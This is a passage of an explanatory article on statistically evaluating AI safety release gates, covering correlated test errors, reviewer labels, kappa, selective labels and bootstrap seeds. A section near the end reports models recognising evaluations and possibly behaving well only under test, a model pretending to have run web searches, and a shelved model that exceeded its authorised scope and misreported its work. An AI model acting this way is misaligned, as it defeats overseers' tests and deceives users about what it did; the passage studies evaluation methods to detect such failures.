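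|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 13 | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 26 | 43.1% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 74 | 29.6% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 377 | 17.9% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

A team can always reach the target by adding tests, if it can find enough with the same error rates and correlation. But each added test also rejects good candidates, and Pollanen proves that under pass-all the share of them kept tends to zero as the suite grows.

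Requiring fewer passes avoids this loss if the tests are nearly independent. At ρ = 0, a gate that requires 15 passes out of 20 meets the 99% target and keeps almost every good candidate. At ρ = 0.1, the gate must require 19 of 20, which keeps 74% of good candidates. At ρ = 0.3, no gate with 20 or 40 tests meets the target, and with 80 tests only pass-all does. Pollanen recommends the smallest *r* that meets the target, because maximising precision alone always leads to pass-all in this model, however many good candidates it rejects.

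An *r*-of-*k* rule makes sense only when all the tests are noisy measurements of one criterion, as five toxicity benchmarks might be. It doesn't suit a toxicity limit combined with a privacy limit, because a model that leaks addresses should fail even if its toxicity score is good. Pollanen says that mandatory requirements belong in separate pass-all checks.

His worked example has 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from one training sweep, and 10 of them are acceptable. The suite has 12 tests with the same error rates as before, and the team assumes ρ is 0.2.

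| Passes required | Good kept, ρ = 0.2 | Precision | Expected false releases | Good kept, ρ = 0.4 | Precision | Expected false releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 94.8% | 56.9% | 7.2 | 92.8% | 26.5% | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 86.0% | 79.2% | 2.3 | 86.1% | 40.2% | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 62.1% | 93.7% | 0.4 | 69.4% | 61.6% | 4.3 |

No gate reaches 99%, even if the team in the example is right about ρ, which it never measured. If ρ is really 0.4, pass-all lets through about 4 flawed checkpoints, where the team expected fewer than one. A team that multiplied the miss rates would have expected 0.0003. Being wrong about ρ by a factor of two lowers precision by 32 points, while relaxing the gate from 12 passes to 11 lowers it by 15.

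These are model calculations for chosen inputs, so 5,182 is not a forecast for a real pipeline. The model gives every test the same error rates and every pair of tests the same correlation. Real suites may have several shared weaknesses, such as one among coding tests and another among tests that reuse a dataset. Hossain and colleagues found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can lower the measured correlation while making majority decisions less reliable. It is also hard to tell from data which kind of dependence a suite has. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, which discusses diagnostic studies of the disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, although they lead to substantially different estimates.

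The model also can't produce a negative correlation like the one between the invented toxicity and privacy checks. Pollanen gives an extreme example in which dependence lowers both error rates. Suppose safe items pass both of two tests or neither, with equal probability, and risky items pass exactly one. Each test alone passes half of the safe items and half of the risky ones. Multiplying the tests' pass rates gives an FN rate of 25% and an FP rate of 75% for a pass-all gate, but its true rates are 0% and 50%.

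ρ is also hard to estimate. It describes hidden scores within one class of candidate, so a team needs labels. Correlations on a public leaderboard won't work because they mix good and bad models, and good models do better on most benchmarks.

### Certifying a gate without the model

Pollanen also gives a procedure that doesn't use the hidden scores. The team first finalizes its tests, their thresholds and a shortlist of *J* gates, such as "10 of 12" and "11 of 12". It then runs the gates on new labelled candidates and counts how many unacceptable and how many acceptable ones each gate clears.

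From the counts the team computes, for each gate, an upper bound U on the FN rate and a lower bound L on the share of good candidates kept, using exact binomial bounds. If the team accepts a total risk δ that any bound is wrong, each of the 2*J* bounds gets a risk of δ/(2*J*). All of them then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the team may compare the gates on the same data and still trust the bound for the one it picks. A gate's precision is at least

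L / (L + Ω × U)

and the team chooses the most lenient gate for which this reaches the target.

This method needs a lot of data. With 20 gates on the shortlist and δ = 5%, each bound gets a risk of 0.125%. For 99% precision with Ω = 100 and L = 0.30, U can be no more than 0.003%. If the gate clears none of *N* unacceptable candidates, then U = 1 − 0.00125^(1/N), which is low enough only when *N* reaches about 221,000. With L = 0.097, *N* must reach about 682,000.

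Even with a single gate instead of a long shortlist, the team would need about 122,000 unacceptable candidates, mainly because good candidates are rare and the precision target is high, which together require a tiny FN rate. The candidates must also be independent and representative of those the gate will face, which checkpoints from one training run may not be. If no gate passes, that doesn't show the gates are bad, because the team may just have too little data.

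### Counting joint decisions

Estimating the gate's own FP and FN rates is far less demanding than certifying 99% precision, and it doesn't require ρ. The analyst counts the whole gate's false positives and false negatives on the labelled items, and these counts already reflect any dependence between the checks. Yang also advises teams to measure the assembled stack.

Teams should run every check on every item, even after one finds a breach. Many automated pipelines stop at the first failure to save time, so their records don't show which other checks would have caught the item. With complete records, a team can work out what each check contributes. At the invented training and alignment stage, for example, adding the privacy check to the toxicity check prevents 7 misses and blocks one more safe item.

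Direct counting requires many more risky items than multiplying the checks' miss rates, which helps to explain the appeal of multiplication. If three checks each miss 10% of risky items, a team can estimate those rates from a few dozen items and multiply them to get 0.1%. At that rate, the team would need about 1,000 risky items on average to see one joint miss. But the 0.1% figure assumes that the checks miss items independently. If they always missed the same items, the gate's FN rate would be 10%.

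## How do we know which items were safe and which were risky?

We have treated the reference labels as correct in all the counts so far. A team has to produce these labels, either by asking experts to review an item, planting a fault in it, or releasing it and waiting to see what happens.

### Reviewers, planted faults and later outcomes

Expert review works for any item, including one that the gate blocked. But reviewers can judge only the evidence that exists before release, which may not show a risk that appears only in heavy use. They may also rely on the same evidence as the gate. If a toxicity scorer gives low scores to insults in a particular dialect, and reviewers look mainly at replies with high scores, they will miss those insults too and the item will count as a correct pass.

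A team can know that an item is risky by planting, or "seeding", a fault in it. For example, an engineer might add customer records to a chatbot's training data and confirm that the new version recites them. If the gate passes that version, the result is a false negative. Seeding is an easy way to get risky items, which are usually scarce, but the resulting FN rate covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Seeding doesn't help estimate the FP rate, because an item without a planted fault may still have other faults.

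Outcomes after deployment come closest to what the gate is supposed to predict. If a chatbot leaks addresses in its first month, it was risky, even if the reviewers thought it was safe. A month without known incidents is weaker evidence that it was safe, because harm can be slow to appear or go unreported, and many teams record only a proxy for harm, such as complaints.

| Source of the label | Works for blocked items? | Main strength | Main weakness |
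|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | yes | covers every item | reviewers can be wrong, sometimes together with the gate |
| Seeded fault | yes | the item is certainly risky | covers only faults that someone thought of |
| Later outcome | no | records harm that really happened | comes late, and no recorded harm doesn't prove safety |

### Two reviewers and Cohen's kappa

Catapang relies on two expert reviewers, who label the items independently and record how confident they are. The reviewers should not see the gate's decision, because a reviewer who knows that the gate blocked an item will probably look harder for a fault. The labels would then agree with the gate too often, and the estimates of both error rates would be too low.

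Before anyone settles disagreements, the analyst computes Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far the reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agree. p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of "risky" labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the invented data set, the two reviewers' labels might look like this:

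| | Reviewer B: safe | Reviewer B: risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: safe** | 96 | 9 |
| **Reviewer A: risky** | 9 | 36 |

The two raters agree on 132 of 150 items, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.88. Each rates 70% of items safe and 30% risky, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71, which is above Catapang's minimum of 0.6.

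The floor is harder to reach when risky items are rare. Suppose each reviewer calls 5 of 100 items risky, and only 2 items appear on both lists. They agree on 94% of the items, a higher rate than in the first example, but kappa is only 0.37. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because two people with the same training and the same documents can make the same mistake. Replacing the reviewers with language models won't necessarily help. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that, according to an Anthropic paper, an AI judge may rate a response safe because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information.

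If kappa is below 0.6, the reviewers discuss how they apply the labels and then label the items again. If it is 0.6 or higher, the majority decides. With two reviewers, every disagreement is a tie, so a third reviewer settles it without seeing the earlier labels or the gate's decision. Catapang rejected the simpler rule of calling every disputed item risky as biased towards caution. In the example, that rule would produce 54 risky items.

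### Leaving out the disputed items

If kappa is still below 0.6 after the second round, Catapang's rule is to exclude the "item" from the primary analysis and report it separately. The wording is ambiguous because kappa is calculated over a set of items, not for a single item. A team could drop the whole set or only the items on which the reviewers still disagree, and it should register its choice before labelling starts. Dropping only the disputed items keeps more data but can make the gate look more accurate than it is.

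Items that divide reviewers tend to be borderline, and a gate is likely to make many of its errors on borderline items. In the example, kappa is high enough for the third reviewer to settle the 18 disputed items. Say that 9 turn out safe and 9 risky, which gives the data set its 105 safe and 45 risky items, and that the 18 include 4 of the gate's 8 false positives and 3 of its 5 false negatives. Dropping them would change the rates considerably:

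| Items analysed | FP rate | FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 8 of 105 (7.6%) | 5 of 45 (11.1%) |
| Without the 18 disputed | 4 of 96 (4.2%) | 2 of 36 (5.6%) |

With all the items, both rates are above Catapang's example null rates of 5% and 10%. Without the disputed ones, both are below.

A team can calculate how much the excluded items could change the error rates, which the number of exclusions alone doesn't show. The gate blocked 10 of the 18 excluded items and passed 8. If all 10 blocked items were safe and all 8 passed items were risky, the FP rate would be 14 in 106 (13.2%) and the FN rate 10 in 44 (22.7%). If all 10 were risky and all 8 were safe, the rates would be 3.8% and 4.3%. Any other split would put each rate between these limits.

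### What wrong labels do to the rates

Labels that nobody disputes can be wrong too. Take a gate with a true FP rate of 5% and a true FN rate of 10%, and suppose that 5% of the items labelled safe are in fact risky. The gate blocks 5% of the truly safe ones and 90% of the risky ones among them, so

apparent FP rate = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 9.25%

Nearly half of the apparent false positives are risky items that were mislabelled as safe and correctly blocked. A gate that caught even more risky items would have a higher apparent FP rate, because it would block more of these mislabelled items. Safe items mislabelled as risky inflate the FN rate. If 5% of the items labelled risky are in fact safe, and the gate passes 10% of risky items and 95% of safe ones, the apparent FN rate is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 14.25%.

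These calculations assume that the gate errs as often on mislabelled items as on correctly labelled items of the same true status. But the gate may also miss subtle faults that the reviewers missed. If it passed every risky item that the reviewers had labelled safe, its apparent FP rate would be 4.75%, slightly below the true 5%, and all those misses would count as correct passes.

The bootstrap can't detect these labelling errors, because a mislabelled item keeps its wrong label each time it is resampled. With 10,000 items labelled safe, a 95% interval around the apparent rate of 9.25% would run from about 8.7% to 9.8%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. Schultzberg warns of a similar problem with language-model judges that compare an old system with a new one. In his example, a judge that is three percentage points less likely to recognise good outputs from the new system makes a real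 improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25 points. Running more test tasks would narrow the interval around that result but wouldn't correct the judge's bias.

If the team knows how often its reviewers err, it can correct the rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to labels, it is

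true share risky = (labelled share risky + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where Se is the probability that the reviewers label a risky item risky, and Sp is the probability that they label a safe item safe. The analyst applies the formula to the blocked items and the passed items separately, then recalculates the two error rates. With Se at 95% and Sp at 97%, the invented data set gives:

| Gate's decision | Items | Labelled risky | Risky after correction |
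|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 48 | 40 | 41.9 |
| Pass | 102 | 5 | 2.1 |

The FP rate drops from 7.6% to 5.7%, and the FN rate from 11.1% to 4.8%.

However, the answer depends heavily on Se and Sp. If Sp were 95% instead of 97%, reviewers would wrongly call about 5 of 102 safe items risky. Those errors would account for every apparent miss, and the formula would give a slightly negative number of risky items among those passed. Measuring an Sp of 97% to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 items known to be safe, several times as many as the study contains.

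The team also needs a more reliable way to determine whether those items were safe or risky, such as a long investigation by a panel. The items should include both blocked and passed ones, since reviewers may be more accurate on one group than on the other. For judges, Schultzberg similarly calls for human labels on outputs from both the old and the new system. The confidence interval also has to allow for uncertainty in Se and Sp, which a bootstrap that resamples only the 150 items treats as exact.

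### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A team can't avoid reviewers' errors by using only later outcomes, because users never see a blocked item and nobody finds out whether it would have harmed them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. In bail decisions, for example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

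If the labels in the invented data set came only from outcomes, the team would know that 5 of the 102 passed items were risky but not how many of the 48 blocked items were. It could calculate Pr(risky | pass), which is 4.9%, but not the FP or FN rate. If all 48 blocked items were risky, the FP rate would be zero and the FN rate 9.4%. If all 48 were safe, the FP rate would be 33.1% and the FN rate 100%.

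Medicine has a milder version of the problem. Doctors often order a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients who tested positive. If researchers calculate the test's accuracy only from the examined patients, they miss many ill people who tested negative, so the test seems more sensitive than it is, an error called verification bias. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed weighting the examined patients in each group, positive and negative, so that they represent the whole group. This correction requires that some patients in both groups were examined and that the doctors' choice of whom to examine depended only on the test result and other recorded facts.

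Blocked items have no outcomes, so outcomes alone can't show which of them were safe and which were risky. Expert review can fill the gap. Suppose the team picks 12 of the 48 blocked items at random, and reviewers find 10 risky and 2 safe. Multiplying by four gives an estimated 40 risky and 8 safe blocked items, which the team can combine with the outcomes of the passed items to estimate both error rates. The sample needs to be random because if reviewers looked only at blocks that engineers had appealed, they would probably see too many mistaken ones, and the estimated false-positive rate would be too high.

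### How a gate can cut off its own labels

Schultzberg of Spotify studies how selective labels affect a gate that ships changes based on offline evaluations, or evals, without an A/B test. Teams usually validate an eval by checking that its scores match human judgements of single outputs, or that it ranks models the way people do. He argues that neither check supports a shipping decision, because the team needs to know whether past changes that raised the eval score also improved the outcome it cares about, such as the share of support requests that a chatbot resolves without human help.

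Showing that an eval predicts A/B test results therefore requires a collection of past changes, each with its effect on the eval and its effect in an A/B test. Clinical researchers face the same problem with biomarkers that stand in for survival, and they call the required relationship between the two effects trial-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves that a relationship within each trial is not enough. In one of his constructions, every treatment works entirely through the biomarker, but half of the treatments help and half harm, and the size of a treatment's effect on the biomarker does not show which it does.

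In Schultzberg's running example, changes in the eval explain 60% of the variation in true online effects, but an analysis that ignores the noise in both measurements would find only 24%. He therefore subtracts the known noise variances before fitting the relationship. A measured eval gain of 2.94 percentage points then predicts an online gain of about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the online gain is normally distributed, such a change has a 10% chance of doing no good, which is the limit he sets. The gate ships changes with measured gains above 2.94 points, rejects those that lower the eval by more than 3.02 points, and sends the rest to an A/B test.

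The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. Schultzberg simulated two kinds of change, which he compares to prompt tweaks and model swaps. The eval explained 72% of the variation in online effects for the first kind and 2% for the second. A gate fitted to both kinds together, with a target false-ship rate of 5%, had a false-ship rate of 10.6% on the second kind.

Once the gate is running, the changes it ships no longer get an A/B test, so new outcomes come only from the middle range. Schultzberg proves that data from this range are compatible with any false-ship rate from 0% to 100% among the shipped changes. The team can still estimate the model's parameters because the gate decides by a recorded eval score, whereas a judge deciding on bail may react to things the analyst never sees. But the team can't check whether the model holds for the shipped changes.

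In another simulation, teams start to find changes that raise the eval without helping users. Larger true eval gains bring smaller online benefits once they exceed 2 points. The gate still ships about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31% of the shipped changes do no good, against a promised limit of 10%. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

Schultzberg proposes sending a random fraction of the changes that the gate would ship to an A/B test. Because the selection is random, the audited changes are representative of all shipped changes. When 40% of shipped changes were audited, a monitor on the results detected the problem in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 periods after it began. The audits don't delay releases, since a change can ship while a small share of users stays on the old version.

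He also suggests auditing some of the changes that the gate would reject. This is reasonable for a product change that may cost a little revenue. But auditing an item that a safety gate has blocked would mean exposing users to a possible harm to find out whether it is real, so the FP rate of such a gate will usually have to be estimated from expert review.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines on its readers. He used part of a public archive of 32,487 experiments. After removing tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, he had 183 independent changes, each replacing one headline with another. For the eval, he used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate how clearly a headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

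After correction for noise, the eval explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The fitted shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the gate shipped nothing and sent all 183 changes to an A/B test, as it should when the evidence is weak. We can't conclude much about evals in general from this result, because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a headline that holds something back may attract more readers.

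### Forecasts and test awareness in frontier models

A developer of frontier models has far fewer releases to learn from, but each one produces a huge number of conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used these conversations to check forecasts against what happened after release. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the same grader counted them in real use after release.

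Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

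The comparison is valuable because few developers publish forecasts that anyone can check. But if the grader misses some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the later measurement will both omit it and still agree. The method also can't check a forecast for a model that OpenAI holds back, because the comparison is only possible after release.

The same work shows how easily models can recognise conventional tests. When GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but in alignment tests the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real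 use.

A risky model can behave well because it recognises the gate's test. The gate then passes it, and reviewers who rely on the same results label it safe. The model enters the table as a correct pass, so the estimated FN rate stays the same when it should have risen, and the estimated FP rate falls slightly. Reviewers need evidence from outside the gate's tests to catch such a case.

When a developer blocks a model, nobody can observe what it would have done in public use. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. The decision may well have been right, but the internal tests can't confirm that, because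 they were the reason for the block and a reference label has to be independent of it. Even with a reliable label, this one case couldn't show how often OpenAI blocks safe models or passes risky ones.

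## How is the bootstrap interval computed, and what does fixing the seed do?

The gates in the invented data set passed 5 of 45 risky items, an FN rate of 11.1%. Another 45 risky items from the same pipeline would probably give a different rate, and the bootstrap estimates how much the rate would vary between samples of this size.

### Letting the sample stand in for the population

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed treating the sample of *n* items as the whole population. New samples of size *n* are drawn from it, with each item having probability 1/*n* on every draw. How a statistic varies around its original value across these new samples approximates how it would vary around the true value across samples from the real population.

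The draws have to be with replacement, because otherwise every resample of 45 would contain the same 45 items and the rate would always be 11.1%. With replacement, a typical resample leaves out about 36% of the items.

The resampled rates centre on 11.1%, whatever the true rate is, so resampling can't improve the estimate. If the 45 items happened to be unusually easy to catch, every resample is drawn from those same easy items. The method also treats the items as independent. If several came from one source, the analyst should resample whole sources rather than individual items.

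For the FN rate, the steps are:

1. Set the seed of the random-number generator.
2. Draw 45 items from the 45 risky ones, with replacement.
3. Calculate the share of the drawn items that the gate passed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 2,000 rates.
5. Sort the rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

In pseudocode:

```
rng = generator(seed = registered_seed)
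repeat 2,000 times:
    sample = draw 45 items from risky_items with replacement, using rng
    rate = (items in sample that the gate passed) / 45
    save rate
sort the saved rates
lower = 50th saved rate
upper = 1,950th saved rate
```

The code seeds the random number generator once, before the loop. Seeding it inside the loop with the same value would draw the same sample 2,000 times and give an interval of zero width.

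Catapang doesn't specify how to group the items for resampling or which kind of bootstrap interval to use. Step 5 gives the percentile interval, the simplest kind. Others, such as the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, use different percentiles of the same resampled rates. A team should register the grouping and the kind of interval, since either can change the result.

Computing costs used to limit the number of resamples. Efron put the cost at $4 for 1,000 resamples of a 40-item problem on Stanford's mainframe. A laptop can now do the same job in a fraction of a second.

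### Drawing from all items, or from each label separately

The steps above draw only from the risky items. The analyst could instead draw 150 items from the full set of 150 and calculate both error rates from each resample. The number of risky items, which is the denominator of the FN rate, would then vary, mostly between 34 and 56.

This makes little difference to the pooled FN rate. Drawing within the label gives an interval from 2.2% to 20.0%, and drawing from all 150 items gives about 2.4% to 21%. But drawing from all items can cause problems in small groups. The training and alignment stage has 50 items, 6 of which produce toxic replies. If the analyst draws 50 items from the 50, the chance of drawing no toxic items is (44/50)^50, or about 1 in 600. Around three of 2,000 resamples would then have an own-risk FN rate of 0/0. Some software drops such resamples silently, and some returns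 an error.

Drawing within each label avoids this. Efron did the same for problems with two groups, resampling each group separately at its original size. Drawing within labels also fits the definitions of the two error rates, because both are conditional on the item's true status, and the number of risky items in the study doesn't indicate how often the gate misses one. But Pr(risky | pass) depends on the mix of items, so the analyst should draw from all items together to let the mix vary.

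The same applies to strata, the groups a team split its sample into in advance. If the team decided to collect 50 items per stage, each resample should also have 50 per stage. Drawing within both stage and label gives the same interval for the pooled FN rate, 2.2% to 20.0%.

### Keeping each item whole

To compare two gates, or two thresholds for one gate, on the same items, the analyst should draw whole items, each with all its metrics and decisions, and calculate both rates from the same resample.

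The training and alignment gate has two possible toxicity limits. At 0.05 it passes 2 of 15 risky items, and at 0.06 it passes those 2 and 2 more, so the FN rate is 13.3 percentage points higher at the looser limit. If the analyst resamples whole items, keeping each item's results at both limits together, the difference depends only on how often the 2 extra items are drawn, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 33.3 points. If the analyst draws a separate set of items for each limit, the interval runs from −13.3 to 40.0 points. The negative values are impossible because a looser limit can't catch more risky items than a stricter one.

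The gain can be large in real comparisons too. Dooskin (2026, *The Judge Knows When It Knows*) tested whether language models can tell from screenshots which version of a web page won an A/B test. Two Gemini models judged the same 159 tests, and Dooskin scored each model by its kappa with the real outcomes. Each kappa had an interval about 0.3 wide. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the interval for the difference between the kappas would have been about 0.43 wide. Dooskin resampled whole tests, keeping both models' answers together, and got an interval 0.23 wide, from −0.152 to 0.076.

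*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends comparing models question by question, which it says can make differences several times smaller detectable. The same principle applies when an item has many measurements. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies models trained on long records of people and households, each participant or household is resampled together with all its observations.

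For a gate with several metrics, the analyst can use one set of 2,000 resamples to compute intervals for every per-metric rate and for any difference between those rates, without running a new simulation.

### A simple rate needs no simulation

When the analyst draws within the label, each of the 45 independent draws has a 5/45, or 1/9, probability of picking an item that the gate missed. The number of misses in a resample therefore follows a binomial distribution with 45 trials and probability 1/9, and standard formulas give its percentiles exactly.

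Efron used this case as his simplest example. He listed direct calculation as the first way to get a bootstrap distribution and repeated random draws, or Monte Carlo simulation, as the second. Direct calculation gives the exact distribution, while simulation approximates it.

| Misses in the resample | FN rate | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
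| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0281 | 0.0331 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.0772 | 0.1103 |
| … | | | |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.0641 | 0.9433 |
| 9 | 20.0% | 0.0329 | 0.9763 |
| 10 | 22.2% | 0.0148 | 0.9911 |

The lower end of the interval is 1 miss, or 2.2%, the smallest number of misses for which the last column reaches 0.025. The upper end is 9 misses, or 20.0%, the smallest number for which it reaches 0.975. In R, `qbinom(c(0.025, 0.975), 45, 5/45)` returns both counts.

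The same calculation gives the percentile intervals for every stage of the invented data set:

| Stage | FP rate | 95% interval | FN rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 of 35 (11.4%) | 2.9% to 22.9% | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 0.0% to 40.0% |
| Training and alignment | 3 of 35 (8.6%) | 0.0% to 20.0% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 0.0% to 33.3% |
| Deployment | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 0.0% to 8.6% | 0 of 15 (0.0%) | 0.0% to 0.0% |
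| All three | 8 of 105 (7.6%) | 2.9% to 13.3% | 5 of 45 (11.1%) | 2.2% to 20.0% |

The intervals are wide, and the pooled ones contain Catapang's example null rates of 5% and 10%. The deployment stage's FN interval has zero width because no resample of 15 correct blocks can contain a miss. This is a known failure of the bootstrap and is not evidence about the gate.

Simulation is still useful when no standard formula fits, as with the mean time to detect an incident, a kappa statistic, or the difference between two thresholds whose errors overlap in a complicated way. Using one procedure for everything is also convenient. But for a plain error rate, one line of code can check the simulated interval against the binomial.

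### What changes with the seed

With the same data and software, fixing the seed produces the same 2,000 resamples and the same interval on every run. Changing the seed changes the resamples, so the interval may change too.

In the 5-of-45 case it moves quite often. The share of resamples with 9 or fewer misses should be 0.9763. With 2,000 resamples, that share varies between seeds with a standard error of

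√(0.9763 × 0.0237 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0034

The cut-off of 0.975 is only 0.0013 below the expected share. About one seed in three produces a share below the cut-off, which raises the upper end from 9 misses to 10, so the team reports 22.2% instead of 20.0%. Only one or two seeds in a hundred move the lower end from 2.2% to 4.4%.

This variation is Monte Carlo error, and more resamples reduce it:

| Resamples | Standard error of the share | Seeds with an upper end of 22.2% |
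|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0034 | about 1 in 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | about 1 in 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | about 1 in 250 |

Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't reduce the error from using a finite number of resamples. If the registered seed is one of the third that give 22.2%, the team and an auditor will both get 22.2% every time they run the script, even though an unlimited number of resamples would give a different value.

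The seed does not affect sampling uncertainty, which comes from having only 45 risky items. Even with unlimited resamples, the interval would still be 2.2% to 20.0%. Efron found the same limit in an experiment with two groups of 10 observations and 100 resamples per data set. His estimates varied between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.026, and he calculated that unlimited resampling would reduce this only to about 0.023.

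Different seeds give slightly different intervals, which can alarm people who expect a single right answer. SAS's *How much does a bootstrap estimate depend on the random number stream?* (2022) describes a typical query from a user who got an interval of 14.52 to 21.19 in SAS while a colleague got 14.585 to 21.42 in R. It considers both equally valid, which is fair unless the difference affects a decision. If a release criterion lies between the corresponding endpoints of two such intervals, the team should add resamples until the results agree.

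A fixed seed lets an auditor check the work. If the auditor reruns the script and gets a different interval, something else has changed, perhaps the labels, the code or the list of excluded items. Without a fixed seed, the auditor couldn't tell such a change from Monte Carlo error.

### Choosing a seed without choosing a result

A team that picks its seed after seeing the intervals can choose a favorable one. Suppose its registered criterion is that the upper end of the FN interval must not exceed 20%. With 5 misses in 45 and 2,000 resamples, about a third of seeds give an interval that fails. If the team tries up to three seeds and keeps the best result, its chance of failing drops to about 1 in 30, even though the gate is unchanged.

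*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) describes the same practice in a drug trial. A statistician finds no effect, reruns the analysis with a new seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. Williams and Schuler call this a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

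Registering the seed with the thresholds prevents this, but only if the registration contains the actual number. Catapang's protocol doesn't give one, so each team would need to add it. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025) describes how a group of physicists avoids seeds typed in by hand, because readers might wonder whether they were chosen for their outcome. Their scripts instead calculate the seed from the name of the data set, using a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks arbitrary. A gate team could do the same with a name such as "deployment-FN-2026", but it would have to register the name first so that it couldn't try different names until one gave a result it liked.

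The physicists also require a different seed for each data set. In the invented data, every stage has 15 risky items. If a script resets the generator to the same seed before each stage, it draws the same positions from all three lists, so when the third item on the data list is drawn twice, the third item on the alignment list is too. The interval for a single stage is unaffected, but the resampled rates of different stages become correlated, so an interval for the pooled rate or for the difference between two stages may be too wide or too narrow. Setting the seed once and not resetting it between stages also solves this.

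The seed alone doesn't guarantee the same result on another machine. R and Python turn the same seed into different draws, and a new version of a library may use a different generator. The generator picks positions in a list, so sorting the items differently changes which ones it draws. The percentile step also varies, because some programs interpolate between neighbouring values and others don't. The team should record the language, the library versions and the order of the items along with the seed.

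Trying other seeds is good practice if the team does it to measure Monte Carlo error and reports every result. The team might keep the registered seed for the headline figure and add that 20 other seeds gave upper ends of 20.0% or 22.2%. More formally, Williams and Schuler call a prediction method stable if the probability that two random seeds give predictions differing by at least ε is no more than δ, where ε and δ are chosen thresholds. For the upper end in the 5-of-45 case, with ε set to one item, δ would have to be 44% with 2,000 resamples, meaning that two analysts who each pick a seed would disagree nearly half the time. With 100,000 resamples, δ would have to be just under 1%.

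### How many resamples are enough?

*Bootstrap tests* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 2000) showed that the number of resamples a hypothesis test needs depends on how close the result is to a boundary. A bootstrap test estimates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, from the share of resamples that are more extreme. With few resamples, the estimate is noisy and the test loses power. In the paper's worst case, a test at the 1% level rejected a false null hypothesis 50% of the time with 99 resamples, but would have done so 62% of the time with unlimited resamples.

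Davidson and MacKinnon suggest at least 399 resamples for a test at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level to keep the loss of power below about one percentage point. Catapang's 2,000 resamples exceed both minimums, but those come from one simulated example and concern tests, so they don't show that 2,000 is enough to estimate the ends of an interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used 10,000 resamples, citing Davidson and MacKinnon, and still found that bootstrap intervals from small samples contained the true value too rarely.

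Davidson and MacKinnon's rule for adding resamples is more useful here. The analyst starts with 99 resamples and stops if the estimated p-value is clearly above or below the level of the test, given its Monte Carlo error. Otherwise, the analyst roughly doubles the number of resamples and checks again, up to a limit such as 12,799. Most of the computing time therefore goes to cases where the p-value is close to the level of the test.

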